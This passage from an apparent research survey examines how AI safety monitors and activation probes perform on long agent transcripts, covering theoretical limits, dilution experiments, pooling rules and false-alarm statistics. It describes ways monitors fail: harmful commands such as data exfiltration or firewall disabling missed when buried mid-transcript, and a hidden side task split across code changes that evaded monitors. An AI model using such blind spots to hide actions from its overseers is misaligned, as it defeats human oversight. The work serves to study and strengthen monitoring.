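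If each ticket number is a single symbol that occurs once before its use, matching resembles copying a string without repeats, which generalised to longer strings. C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, with guarantees for training on growing vocabularies. Real identifiers such as commit hashes are the difficult case because they are long strings in which characters repeat.

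Even with only two accounts, tracking requires deciding whether the number of swaps is even, which no C-RASP program can do. Reachability is already too hard for a limit transformer with two links. Suppose the first half of a transcript can copy a secret into any subset of m files, and the second half uploads one of them. The monitor then has to store m bits, as with issued tickets in matching, and a limit transformer cannot carry that many from the first half to the second.

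The theorems support the three predictions of success more firmly than the predictions of failure, which rest on experiments. A learner might still generalise on a task that has no C-RASP program, for example if its networks become more complex as the inputs grow.

### Pretrained language models as monitors

These theorems and most of the experiments concern small transformers trained from scratch on one task. A deployed monitor is usually a large language model that has already been trained on very long and varied texts, so the predictions may not carry over.

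Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested this by fine-tuning a pretrained GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on retrieval and copying tasks with inputs of up to 100 tokens, then evaluating it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. The model kept perfect accuracy on the six tasks that have a C-RASP program with positional information, such as finding what followed the first occurrence of a token. Accuracy fell on the four tasks without such a program, including finding what followed the last occurrence, which is close to what the since property requires.

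The theory predicted performance less well without fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, prompted with a few examples, copied strings of up to 50 tokens with repeated symbols almost perfectly, although no program exists for that task, but did badly at finding what followed a symbol's first occurrence, although a program exists for that. Copying errors did appear on meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens, and almost all began at a token with more than one possible successor. Pretraining seems to determine which abilities a prompt brings out, while the predicted weaknesses return on longer inputs.

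*Extrapolation by Association* (2025), however, found that training the pretrained model SmolLM-360M on a structurally related task alongside the main one helped it handle longer main-task inputs than those it had trained on. An unrelated control task did not help. A monitor's pretraining may include long inputs that exercise the same skill, so the monitor may generalise to longer transcripts than the length of its fine-tuning transcripts suggests.

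Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether these limits matter for models trained on very long contexts. The models they tested are also much weaker than those available in late 2026, and a monitor that writes out its reasoning can keep track of the last approval in its notes. For a monitor that gives only a score, the since property would be a good first test, on long sessions where readings and approvals repeat irregularly and the last one is far back.

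## How monitors perform on long transcripts in experiments

Language models used as monitors miss harmful actions more often as transcripts grow, even when the action is a single obvious command. Dilution explains part of this, but the architecture alone can't account for the misses, because models with similar architectures differ widely on the same task and many do better when they reason before answering.

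### One harmful action among 800,000 harmless tokens

For *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger built long transcripts in two ways. In the first, they added a harmful command to one of the agent's shell calls in a harmless session with the coding agent Claude Code. The command either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. In the second, they took a transcript from MonitorBench, a benchmark for monitors, in which an agent deliberately disables a firewall, and added harmless Claude Code sessions either only before it or on both sides.

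GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as monitors. Each read the whole transcript with a prompt similar to one that Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact, and had to begin its answer with "true" or "false". Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. They did not measure the false-positive rate more precisely than that, so comparing one model across transcript lengths is more reliable than comparing different models.

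The models missed the firewall attacks 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 harmless tokens came first as they did in the original transcripts. The commands added to coding sessions are much easier to recognise, but none of the models caught all of them in long transcripts either. Opus 4.6 accepts a million tokens, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in March 2026, so the input limit does not explain its misses.

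Detection was worst when the harmful action was in the middle. With 500,000 tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended thinking (written reasoning before the answer) caught only 5% of the attacks. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also got worse, but by much less.

Dilution predicts failure on a single planted event, but it does not explain why events are hardest to detect in the middle of a transcript, since the dispersion formula does not depend on an event's position. Position encodings could cause this effect, as could training on text whose most important parts come first or last.

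More reasoning usually raised detection, with the same weights catching actions they otherwise missed. One plausible reason is that a reasoning monitor can copy a suspicious command into its notes, close to where it gives its verdict. However, Opus 4.6 did not use a larger thinking budget when given one, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from more reasoning on the firewall transcripts with text added in front.

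### Repeated checks, reminders and fine-tuning

Martin and Roger also ran the monitor repeatedly during a session, each time on the whole transcript so far. More frequent checks caught more attacks, because a check was more likely to come soon after the harmful action. The models could identify the added commands when the transcript stopped immediately afterwards, which shows that they could interpret the commands. But rereading takes a lot of compute, since without caching, checking a 500,000-token transcript at 100 evenly spaced points requires the monitor to process about 25 million tokens.

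A method that takes less compute is to insert a reminder after every tool call that tells the monitor to look for harmful actions. This helped with the obvious commands but not with the subtler firewall attacks when there were 300,000 tokens on each side. The theory suggests that reminders might help by giving the model a place to judge each action while it is still recent, so that at the final position it only has to find a reminder where it judged an action harmful. A reminder would not help if the model failed to recognise the action as harmful at that point.

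Martin and Roger then fine-tuned an older model, GPT-4.1, on inputs of 65,000 tokens:

| Training data | Commands added to coding sessions | Firewall transcripts with text in front |
|---|---|---|
| Real transcripts with a generated one-line attack | Large improvement | No significant improvement |
| Generated logs with a policy to check, such as spending approvals | Small improvement | Worse |

Making the generated logs more varied did not help. The large improvement shows that training can make a model better at classifying long transcripts, so the original weights were not the best the architecture allows. But the model may have only learned to notice commands that look out of place, which would explain why the gain did not carry over to the firewall attacks.

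Newer models have since replaced all three monitors. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI named Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the group's capability index. No one appears to have published a comparable test of either model on transcripts this long, so the miss rates from May might not describe today's best monitors. Later studies cover other classifiers, shorter inputs or different tasks.

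### Separating dilution from length

Adding harmless text to an input makes it longer and reduces the share that is harmful. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated these two effects in 15 classifiers that screen prompts and replies for harmful content, counting the strict and loose settings of two models as separate classifiers. In one set of tests, they placed a harmful passage in neutral Wikipedia text, and in the other, they filled the entire input with copies of the passage to keep the harmful share at 100%.

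| Input | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage in Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Copies of the harmful passage only | 85.4% | 67.5% |

The difference between the rows grew from 9 points to 42, so dilution caused most of the loss. Detection also fell by 18 points in the second row, where every part of the input is harmful. This drop is harder to fit to the theory, because a monitor that averages should do no worse as such an input grows. Chen and colleagues suggest input limits and positions beyond those in training as possible causes. Developers train these classifiers almost entirely on short text, and hundreds of copies of one passage are also unlike their normal inputs.

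In six of the models, Chen and colleagues measured attention at the token where the model gives its verdict. The harmful passage's share of attention was three to five times smaller in the longest inputs than in the shortest. The longest inputs were 128 times longer, so the attention heads were still far from spreading their attention evenly. The models' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank along with the passage's share of attention.

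Two interventions tested whether this was the cause. Letting the model see only the harmful passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Multiplying attention on the passage by 8, in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured it, raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads did not help. Attention at the final token therefore matters, but boosting it in those heads helps much less than removing the surrounding text. The extra text may also change how earlier positions represent the harmful passage, which boosting attention does not undo.

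Irrelevant text reduces accuracy less in some retrieval tasks. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports accuracy of 96–99% with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. When the experimenters hid the filler but left the remaining tokens at their original positions, accuracy fell to 48–54%, apparently because training had never included such large gaps between positions. The paper attributes the decline on long inputs to competition for attention. This agrees with the dispersion formula, in which near matches can matter more than length.

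The result may not carry over to monitors, though. Retrieval is easier because the question specifies what to look for, whereas a monitor has to recognise harm that the prompt describes only in general terms. An experiment that varied the number of similar but harmless commands in a transcript of fixed length would help show how much competition from them affects monitors.

### Monitors that hold up and monitors that collapse

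The length test in *The Oversight Gap* includes a case that no monitor can solve. A company's assistant states a piece of personal data in the middle of a session, and the monitor must decide whether the data belongs to the user or leaked from another customer. The experiment draws both values at random from the same list, so the transcript contains no evidence either way. Balanced accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% from 2 turns to 64, which matches the total-variation floor.

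In the second condition, the monitor also received a rerun of the same request with the other customer's data changed, and a rule to block if the stated value differed between the two runs. Seven models averaged 90.0% on two-line exchanges and 86.3% on sessions of 16 turns. As sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points and ended little better than chance, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Scores on short sessions did not predict which models would get worse.

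The rule requires a form of matching, but the list of possible values is short enough for a fixed transformer to handle. The experiment also limited verdicts to 40 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning. All seven monitors are language models applying the same rule to the same kind of record, so the differences probably come from their training or the details of their design.

*LongGuard* found similarly large differences on longer inputs. From the shortest inputs to the longest, detection fell from 86.4% to 0.1% for WildGuard-7B, but only from 83.7% to 68.9% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B. Some of WildGuard's drop came from formatting errors, which Chen and colleagues counted as wrong answers and which affected about 40% of its answers to the longest inputs. Detection by GuardReasoner-8B, which reasons before it answers, fell from 88.4% to 44.5%, so reasoning does not always prevent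 large losses on long inputs.

### Longer trajectories are also harder to judge

Padding experiments control length but produce artificial transcripts. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 1,000 complete records of agents working on question answering, web research and other tool-use tasks. Human experts labelled each of 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on. The paper tests how well twenty language models reproduce these labels.

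Fan and colleagues report step accuracy, the share of all steps labeled correctly, and first-error accuracy, the share of records for which the model identifies the first wrong step or correctly finds no error. On the longest quarter of records in each dataset, step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower and first-error accuracy was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped a lot without thinking but stayed relatively stable with thinking, which is consistent with what Martin and Roger found for Opus 4.6.

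These records are short for coding agents, averaging between about 3 and 16 agent steps depending on the dataset and whether the agent succeeded, so dilution over hundreds of thousands of tokens can't explain the drop. A simpler explanation is that longer records give the model more steps to misjudge. Suppose it judges each step correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. To locate the first error, it must judge every step up to that point correctly. Even with the same accuracy on each step, it would succeed 59% of the time if the error is at step 5 but only 21% of the time if it is at step 15.

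Longer records also tend to come from harder tasks, and in three of the four datasets, failed attempts were longer than successful ones. In these experiments, language models judged long records less well, but the results don't show how much of that was due to length.

### Longer windows and false alarms

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing near-identical plans. The researchers took correct plans for agents in an online shop and in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, and replaced one action with a wrong one that the software would still accept. A monitor saw either the correct or the wrong action, along with the zero, one, two, four or seven actions before it, and decided whether to approve the plan before the agent carried it out.

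The table gives two rates for three of the six monitors in the shop. The first is the share of wrong plans that the monitor rejected, and the second is the share of correct plans that it rejected:

| Actions reviewed at once | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% / 41.9% | 98.5% / 3.2% | 95.5% / 9.7% |
| 2 | 79.5% / 19.4% | 100% / 19.4% | 100% / 29.0% |
| 3 | 89.5% / 54.8% | 100% / 32.3% | 99.0% / 54.8% |
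| 5 | 91.5% / 80.6% | 100% / 74.2% | 99.5% / 90.3% |
| 8 | 97.0% / 93.5% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The monitors rejected more of the wrong plans when windows were longer, but at eight actions, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every plan, right or wrong. For all six monitors in both settings, the difference between the rejection rates for wrong and correct plans was largest at one or two actions. The shop had only 31 correct plans, so each one accounts for about 3 percentage points of the rate for correct plans, but AppWorld had 200 and showed the same pattern less sharply.

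Dilution can't explain why monitors rejected more correct plans in longer windows, because those windows contained fewer tokens. The actions in a window had not yet run, so the monitor lacked their results. A plan to look up an order and then refund it, for example, is hard to check without the result of the lookup. When Han and colleagues supplied those results, Llama rejected only 29.0% of correct eight-action plans in the shop. Adding meaningless padding instead left the rate at 96.8%. In AppWorld, the missing results explained less of the increase. A long window can therefore make a monitor less accurate because the monitor lacks evidence, which is closer to the total-variation floor than to a failure of attention.

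Two further results do resemble those from long transcripts. Qwen2.5-14B caught only 23.7% of errors in the fourth of eight actions, against 100% of those in the last, although it also rejected every correct plan of that length. After fine-tuning on windows of one and two actions, it still rejected 93.5% of correct eight-action plans. The training did not generalise even to windows four times as long, though missing results may be responsible here too.

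### Moved thresholds and lost information

Martin and Roger's monitors missed harmful actions, while Han and colleagues' monitors rejected harmless ones. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless records higher suspicion scores than harmful ones. Each of these failures can occur because all of a monitor's scores have shifted or because the scores of harmful and harmless records have moved closer together, and a new threshold fixes only the shift.

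The May results do not show whether monitors became worse at ranking records or only gave all records lower scores. Suppose that scores are normally distributed, with the same spread, for records that should be flagged and for records that should not, and that a monitor starts with 2% false alarms and 1% misses. If all scores fall by the same amount until it misses 30%, it ranks records exactly as well as before, but its false-alarm rate drops to about 1 in 17,000. A test that only checks whether false alarms stay below 2% would not detect this shift.

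*LongGuard* reports that the strict version of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B detected 87.9% of harmful inputs at the shortest length and 33.5% at the longest, while the share of harmless inputs it passed rose from 84.8% to 95.3%. Under the same assumption about scores, a shift alone would have lowered detection only to about 70%. The further drop implies that the score distributions for harmful and harmless inputs moved closer together, from about 2.2 standard deviations apart to 1.2. The classifier therefore needed recalibration, but it had also become worse at separating harmful inputs from harmless ones, which no change of threshold could fix.

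Han and colleagues asked six monitors for error probabilities to test whether longer windows worsened their ranking of plans or shifted their scores. In the shop, longer windows made all six worse at giving wrong plans higher error probabilities than correct ones. In AppWorld, five of the six showed no detectable change in ranking, which suggests that their scores had shifted. Even there, choosing a new threshold on separate data recovered only 5% to 50% of the loss relative to reviewing a single action.

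### Harm spread over many steps

Martin and Roger tested only attacks that occupy a short section of the transcript, and they say that attacks spread over many steps could be harder to detect. There is little evidence on such attacks, and most of it is indirect.

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested rules that require a monitor to combine facts from different steps. They used 300 agent records with a median length of 27,800 tokens, and had two sizes of the language model Gemma 4 read each record in full. The table gives the AUC for each rule:

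| Rule | 12 billion parameters | 31 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No email to an outside address the user did not mention | 0.668 | 0.588 |
| No email to any recipient the user did not mention | 0.591 | 0.630 |
| No address in a spreadsheet that the user did not mention | 0.642 | 0.649 |
| No more than $100 in payments altogether | 0.924 | 0.986 |

The first three rules depend on matching addresses across the record, and the fourth on a running total. This fits the theory, in which transformers handle counts more easily than matching, though a single large payment may often be enough to break the fourth rule. The larger model scored barely higher overall (0.713 against 0.706). The smaller model's average rose to 0.772 when it listed the relevant actions before answering, so some of its errors came from how it used the record. Nagarajan and colleagues did not vary the length of the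 records.

*LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark for language models in general, varies length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Over that range, recall of stated facts stayed fairly steady, while performance on state tracking declined smoothly. In state tracking, as with the tracking property, missing any one step can spoil the answer. *LEAPS* also found that a longer written answer helped only up to about 16,000 tokens.

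The closest test of spread-out harm is a study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026), which *The Oversight Gap* describes. They split a hidden side task across several changes to a codebase, and the task could still evade monitors that saw more of the accumulated history.

In theory, longer transcripts should make a small violation repeated at a steady rate easier to detect, and a harmful chain of individually harmless steps harder. An experiment could test both predictions by dividing the same harm among 1, 10 or 100 steps in transcripts of equal length, once as repetitions and once as a chain.

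## How the pooling rule of a probe decides what it detects

An activation probe scores every token, then uses a pooling rule to combine thousands or millions of scores into one. When Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts of about 900,000 tokens, the share of attacks missed ranged from 0% to 99%, depending largely on the pooling rule. The probes that missed no attacks also flagged between 7% and 82% of harmless prompts of similar length.

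### Six ways to combine scores

Let sⱼ be the score of token j in a transcript of n tokens. Mean pooling returns

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j.$$

As the earlier calculation showed, this loses a single event in a long transcript but makes a lasting shift easier to detect.

Attention pooling computes a second number aⱼ for each token from a learned query and uses it to weight the average:

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{a_j}\, s_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

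As in any softmax head, one harmful token keeps a large share of the weight among n tokens only if its score aⱼ exceeds those of ordinary tokens by about ln n. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers have added a decay to this rule, citing a November 2026 post by Makelov and colleagues. The simplest decay would lower aⱼ by a constant λ for every token that follows. This bounds the total weight of older tokens, so extra length stops diluting a recent event. But with λ = 0.01, an event 1,000 tokens back keeps less than 0.005% of its original weight.

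Maximum pooling returns the highest sⱼ. A single high score therefore keeps the result high however long the transcript is. But the result doesn't reflect how often high scores occur, so a transcript with one failed call can get the same result as a transcript with a thousand.

The maximum of rolling means averages over short windows first and then takes the highest average:

$$\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{a_j}\, s_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{a_j}}.$$

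Kramár and colleagues use windows of w = 10 tokens. If the weights are equal and the noise is independent across tokens, averaging the scores in a window reduces the noise by a factor of √10. Ten neighbouring harmful tokens therefore need to stand out only about a third as much as under maximum pooling, but a lone harmful token needs to stand out about three times as much.

A moving average updates a running value at each token, and the probe returns the highest value it reaches:

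$$m_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}.$$

Kramár and colleagues credit this rule to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. With the usual α = 0.5, a token ten positions back has a weight of less than 0.05%, so the rule behaves much like a slightly smoothed maximum.

Recurrent pooling also updates a stored state, but it learns how much to overwrite at each token. Alfano and colleagues use a small network called a minGRU, in which each component of the state follows

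$$h_t = (1-z_t)\, h_{t-1} + z_t\, c_t.$$

The gate zₜ, between 0 and 1, and the new value cₜ depend only on the current token's features. An event stays in the state as long as later gates are close to 0. For half of its contribution to remain after 100,000 tokens, the gates have to average about 0.000007 or less.

Such a network could compute the since property. Its gate opens to store +1 whenever the agent reads a secret and −1 whenever an approval occurs. The gate stays shut for all other events, so the state always shows whether a secret reading or an approval came last. The network can't tell an odd number of swaps from an even one in this way, because repeating the same event moves each component steadily towards one value rather than back and forth.

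### What the activations already contain

Maximum pooling can detect the order of events because a probe reads a model's activations, and the activation at an upload can contain information about everything before it. If each score depended only on its own event, "read, upload" and "upload, read" would have the same maximum. But if the activation at an upload encodes that no approval has come since the last reading, the probe can give that upload a high score, which the maximum preserves.

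The theoretical limits therefore apply to the model's layers and the pooling rule together. Mean or attention pooling adds roughly one more attention head at the end, and constant-depth circuits can also compute a maximum, so with logarithmic precision the combination stays inside TC0. Adding a minGRU in exact arithmetic also keeps it inside TC0, because the minGRU's state is a sum of products and TC0 circuits can multiply many numbers together. If TC0 differs from NC1, a probe using any of the six rules cannot solve the tracking property in general.

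In practice, it matters more whether the model represents the relevant fact at the layer the probe reads. The model learned to continue text, and representing the fact that an upload lacked approval may not help it do that. The probe also can't use anything computed in later layers. Alfano and colleagues read the activations entering the 27th layer of Beam, a model from Reflection AI, so their probe can use only what the first 26 layers have computed.

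### The price of taking a maximum

Four of the six rules end by comparing the highest of many values with a threshold. Alfano and colleagues' recurrent probe is one of them, because it produces a score after every token and raises an alarm as soon as one is too high. Every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each token of a harmless transcript crosses the threshold with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm is

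$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each token in a harmless transcript independently has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the monitor, the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts at 1,000 tokens and 63% at a million. In practice, neighbouring tokens get similar scores, which lowers the false positive rate. If scores come in runs of 100 nearly identical values, a million tokens give only about 10,000 independent chances of a false positive, and the monitor flags about 1% of harmless transcripts.

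The threshold therefore has to rise with length. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of n independent scores is typically close to √(2 ln n), which is 3.7 for 1,000 tokens and 5.3 for a million. Holding false alarms at 1% requires thresholds of 4.3 and 5.6, so a harmful token that scores above 5.6 is detected at either length. With mean pooling, a single token would have to score about 74 at 1,000 tokens and about 2,300 at a million to have an even chance of detection.

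This advantage depends on how rare extreme scores are. If the probability of a score above x falls only in proportion to 1/x³, the highest of 1,000 scores is around 10 and the highest of a million is around 100. A few harmless passages with very high scores, such as real attacks quoted in a security course, could similarly raise the maximum for a real probe. The threshold for a maximum should therefore be set using harmless transcripts of the same length as those the monitor will read.

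### When the mean wins, when the maximum wins and when no rule works

Statisticians have worked out which rule is best for a simple model of this problem. In a harmless transcript, all n scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a harmful one, each score has a small probability ε of coming from a normal distribution with a higher mean μ instead:

$$\varepsilon = n^{-\beta}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2r \ln n}.$$

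A larger β makes harmful tokens rarer, and a larger r makes them stand out more. Building on results by Yuri Ingster, Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, describe a sharp boundary for β between 1/2 and 1:

$$\rho(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12 & \text{if } \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34, \\ \big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\big)^2 & \text{if } \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

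When n is large, the best test makes almost no errors if r is above ρ(β), and no test does much better than guessing if r is below it.

The second line of the formula is the detection boundary for the maximum score. A harmful transcript has about n^(1−β) harmful tokens, and the highest of them scores about μ + √(2(1−β) ln n). This exceeds the typical highest harmless score, √(2 ln n), when √r + √(1−β) is above 1.

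When β is below 3/4, counting high scores works better than taking the maximum. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of scores above 2μ fluctuates by about n^(1/2−2r) in a harmless transcript, and harmful tokens add about n^(1−β−r) to it. The addition is larger than the fluctuation when r is above β − 1/2, which is the first line of the formula. The best threshold is 2μ rather than μ because harmless scores are much rarer above 2μ.

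The table shows how far above normal each harmful token has to score in a transcript of a million tokens. The columns for the best rule and the maximum come from the limiting formulas. The column for the mean gives the score that moves the average by one standard deviation.

| Harmful tokens in a million | Best possible rule | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 100 |
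| 32 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 32 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 316 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | About 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

In a transcript of n = 1 million tokens, taking the maximum score works best when up to about 32 tokens (n^(1/4)) are harmful, and taking the mean becomes competitive above about 1,000 (√n). Between those counts, both rules discard useful evidence. For example, suppose the scores of 500 tokens are each raised by 2.5 standard deviations, and the monitor may flag 1% of harmless transcripts. The mean then catches 14% of harmful transcripts and the maximum catches 38%, but counting the tokens that score more than 4 standard deviations above normal catches about 99%.

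That threshold of 4 suits this example, and a monitor's designer would not normally know how many harmful tokens to expect. Donoho and Jin's solution, called higher criticism after a remark by the statistician John Tukey, tries every threshold. With N(t) as the number of scores above t and p(t) as the probability that a harmless score exceeds t, it computes

$$\max_t\ \frac{N(t) - n\,p(t)}{\sqrt{n\,p(t)\,(1-p(t))}}.$$

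They proved that, with enough observations, this statistic succeeds everywhere above the boundary, even when β and r are unknown. The number of observations needed can be very large. In one of their examples, with β = 0.5 and r = 0.05, the statistic's expected signal is still below its threshold at ten billion observations.

These results do not depend heavily on the scores being normally distributed. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derives the boundary for a general class of distributions and shows that higher criticism remains optimal under mild conditions. The shape of the harmful scores' distribution does affect where the boundary lies, and *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reports that their variance alone has a surprisingly strong effect.

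Independence is the less realistic assumption for transcripts, because harmful tokens come in passages. According to the table, no rule can reliably detect ten scattered tokens that each score 2 standard deviations above normal. If the ten tokens are adjacent, the average over a ten-token window is 2 × √10, or 6.3, standard deviations above normal, which exceeds a threshold of 5.6. A rolling mean can therefore detect a passage whose tokens would be undetectable if they were scattered. Correlated noise reduces this advantage, because averaging ten nearly identical scores removes little noise.

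### Training on short prompts and testing on long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to detect cyberattack requests, using Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on short prompts. They also set the thresholds on short prompts, penalising false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. For the long tests, they combined a short request with whole code repositories. The harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

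| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Maximum with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
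| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison, because the moving-average probe is trained as a mean probe and differs only in how it pools scores at test time. That change alone reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. The per-token scores evidently contained the signal, and averaging them over 900,000 tokens removed it.

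The two attention probes have the same architecture but different weights. Training on long prompts reduced the misses from 87.9% to 1.3%, so the failure of the first was not a limit on what attention pooling can express. The extra cost, 22-fold in this case, came mainly from activations that no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The table also doesn't show how many attacks a threshold chosen on long prompts would have recovered. The attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts at all, so there was room to lower its threshold. (The paper says at one point that attention probes overtrigger on long inputs, but these results show the opposite.)

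The Gaussian calculation matches the direction of the false alarms under maximum pooling, but it does not explain the difference between 7.8% and 82.1%. Part of the reason may be that these probes take a separate maximum for each head and add them up. In the Gaussian model, the typical maximum is about one standard deviation higher at 900,000 tokens than at 10,000. With 20 heads, the sum rises by about 20 of these standard deviations, much more than it varies between prompts of the same length. The random starting weights may also have contributed, since they affected some of the maximum probes especially strongly.

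The maximum of rolling means did well on both kinds of error without any long training data, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. An architecture found by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it, did about equally well. A better pooling rule does not help when the tokens get low scores, and the rolling-means probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised inside a story.

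### Why short inputs favour other rules

On short inputs, averaging often works best. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Attention, mean pooling and an average weighted by the scores themselves did best. Maximum pooling and rolling means were generally worse, though they came close on one set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this is because stakes usually depend on the whole conversation, while a maximum depends only on the highest-scoring token.

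*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared last-token, mean and attention pooling for deception, high stakes and sycophancy, and found that the best rule depends on the behaviour and the data. The paper also reports dilution on inputs of about 50 tokens. Formatting markers, identical in every example, made up 53% of the tokens in the high-stakes training data and weakened the pooled signal until Bajwa and Poesio excluded them.

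A developer who compares pooling rules only on short examples could choose mean or attention pooling and get a probe that misses nearly everything it should detect in a long session.

### Labelling passages instead of whole transcripts

A label for a whole transcript doesn't show which tokens made the transcript harmful. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide agent transcripts into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and label each chunk. Chunks got no label if the answer was still uncertain after further questions. The training set has about a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations with a median length of 18,600 tokens. During training, the highest-scoring tokens in a chunk count most, so a harmful chunk needs only a few high scores and a harmless chunk must have none.

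The resulting monitor, Iris Cyber Probe, has about 350,000 parameters. Its threshold was set on separate data to flag 5% of harmless transcripts. On test transcripts, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of the harmless transcripts. Kimi K3, a large language model that reads the text, detected 72.7% of the harmful chunks with a threshold set the same way.

Alfano and colleagues trained six architectures on the same labels. The partial AUC in the table measures detection only at thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless items, scaled so that chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1:

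| How the probe combines tokens | Partial AUC, chunks | Partial AUC, transcripts | Harmful chunks detected | Harmless chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, minGRU (Iris) | 0.884 | 0.950 | 93.1% | 10.8% |
| Recurrent, Mamba-2 | 0.878 | 0.947 | 93.3% | 12.1% |
| Attention to recent tokens, minGRU for the rest | 0.875 | 0.949 | 94.2% | 13.2% |
| Full attention | 0.871 | 0.951 | 95.5% | 16.0% |
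| Each token by itself | 0.835 | 0.939 | 83.3% | 8.7% |
| Attention pooling with fixed queries | 0.786 | 0.930 | 88.4% | 16.7% |

The architectures differ much more in how well they locate harm than in how well they detect that a transcript contains it. Attention pooling with fixed queries (the formula given earlier) located harm less well than scoring each token separately. A plausible reason is that its output at any point is an average over everything so far. After a harmful request, the score can stay high while the model refuses, and a new harmful step much later changes the score less than an early one would.

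Whole-transcript labels had a similar effect. When Alfano and colleagues trained the same minGRU on them, its partial AUC for locating harmful requests fell from about 0.90 to between 0.60 and 0.65, but the minGRU became slightly better at classifying whole transcripts. The better kind of label therefore depends on whether the alarm should stop a particular action or send a finished session for review.

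The 10.8% flag rate for harmless chunks overstates how often Iris raised false alarms. It flagged only 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless transcripts. In transcripts with some harmful content, it flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, but many of those that Alfano and colleagues read did appear harmful. A more serious weakness is that in 28% of the harmful transcripts, the first alarm came after the first harmful chunk, which may be too late to block an action.

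In the synthetic test transcripts, detection declined for both the probes and the language models that read the text as more tokens preceded a chunk. Iris performed best at every length. Alfano and colleagues caution that length alone may not explain the decline, because later chunks also differ in content. Only 29 transcripts had chunks with more than 128,000 tokens before them.

False alarms on long sessions were rarer than the calculation for independent tokens suggests. If a 5% false-alarm rate at 19,000 tokens accumulated with length, a monitor would flag about 93% of harmless million-token sessions. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, Iris flagged 0.56% and attention pooling flagged 1.62%. The 5% rate came from harmless transcripts chosen to be difficult, many of them on the borderline between security work and attack. Ordinary coding probably contains few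 borderline passages, so their number matters more than the number of tokens. The false-alarm rate could be much higher at a company that does security testing.

### Cascades

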